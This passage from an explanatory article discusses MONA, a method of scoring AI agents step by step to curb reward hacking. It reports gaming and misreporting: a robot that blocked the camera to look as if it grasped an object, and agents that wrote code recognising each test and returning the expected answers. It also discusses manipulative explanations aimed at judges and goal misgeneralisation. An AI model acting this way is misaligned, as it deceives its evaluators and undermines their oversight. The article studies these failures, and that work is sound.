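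Farquhar and colleagues reply that the misleading promise is a single-step exploit, which other methods should handle. They recommend combining foresight ratings with better tools for the judge, because hindsight ratings let multi-step exploits return, as happened with the loan applications. Experiments support both positions because the positions concern different failures. Seeing consequences makes a judge more accurate, but it also gives the agent a reason to arrange those consequences. Which risk is greater depends on how well the judge can predict and how much the agent can change what the judge will see.

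### A hand in front of an object

A judge can also misinterpret what she sees. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot had learned from comparisons between clips, the method of Christiano and colleagues, rather than from human scores.

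OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to judge. The evaluators had failed because the image was flat, not because they couldn't predict the future. A short-sighted agent could have learned the same trick, since moving the hand into the right line of sight would immediately improve its rating. The remedy was simple, but it depended on someone noticing the problem.

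Judges often rely on a language model's written reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues concluded from their experiments that training against judgements of that reasoning can make it less informative.

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits like the robot's. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This didn't increase their reward in the end, but only because such programs were long and the reward penalised length. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step exploits are still less of a problem than multi-step ones, because a single step offers fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation and the designer can make steps small enough to limit the damage. They also argue that an exploit confined to one step is more likely to make the agent's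 behaviour useless than dangerous.

One commenter on the post objected that an agent trained on a judge's opinion of each step would learn to impress the judge instead of getting things done. A member of the team replied with the example of booking a restaurant. If the judge carelessly approves a click on the menu, she can approve going back at the next step, so the agent wastes a click but still makes the booking. He also suggested letting the judge see the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many simple errors but slightly relax the ban on outcomes.

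The reply works for mistakes that are visible and reversible. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes considers a harder case, in which the agent explains why it proposes a step. He expects training to favour explanations that earn high scores, and these may gradually become manipulative where the judge can't check the facts. He accepts that this is much less bad than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape their control.

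### Plans the judge wouldn't approve

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to produce this move, known as Move 37, because a human judge would have given it a low score.

AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or exploit the reward, and the judge can't tell which. Training with MONA gives up both kinds of move. In January 2025, its developers thought this wasn't worthwhile for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They meant MONA for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

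People disagree about how much useful behaviour MONA would prevent. The agent can still surpass its judge by working faster, or by finding a plan that the judge recognises as good once the agent explains it. In the loan experiment, the agent's decisions improved with training even though agent and judge were copies of the same model. But part of the agent's reward came from the correct decisions in the data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the judge's ratings alone.

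Byrnes expects scoring steps to have very large drawbacks for advanced systems. He compares the agent to an employee who, whenever she writes an email, believes that the world will end when she presses "Send" and that her boss will then judge the email without sending it. So she has no reason of her own to care whether anyone replies. If a step makes sense only to someone who knows the whole project, her boss may have to redo much of the work to judge it properly.

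The existing experiments can't show whether scoring steps makes an agent safer. Both tasks with language models had only two steps, and the longer task took place on a grid of 16 cells. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also tried to make more realistic tasks, but found it too difficult to get ordinary reinforcement learning to work over many steps with the language models of the time.

### An agent can still look ahead

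Removing the incentive to plan an exploit doesn't guarantee that the agent won't carry one out. The approved steps could happen to lead to an exploit, or the agent could have acquired long-term goals in some other way.

Byrnes considers the second possibility the main weakness of the argument. A judge's opinion depends partly on the future, so an agent has to form expectations about the future to predict what the judge will approve. The agent may come to want certain things to happen, and training will strengthen that desire as long as it helps the agent choose steps the judge likes. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system learns a goal that fits the training rewards but leads to different behaviour elsewhere.

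If a preference for a particular future ever lowers the agent's approval scores during training, the next update will weaken that preference. But a capable agent might first encounter such a conflict when a single step is enough to do irreversible harm, and a low score afterwards would come too late. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah consider this a reasonable concern. They add that an agent could reason about its own future and choose one step that commits it to a long plan, even though its training never rewarded it for doing so.
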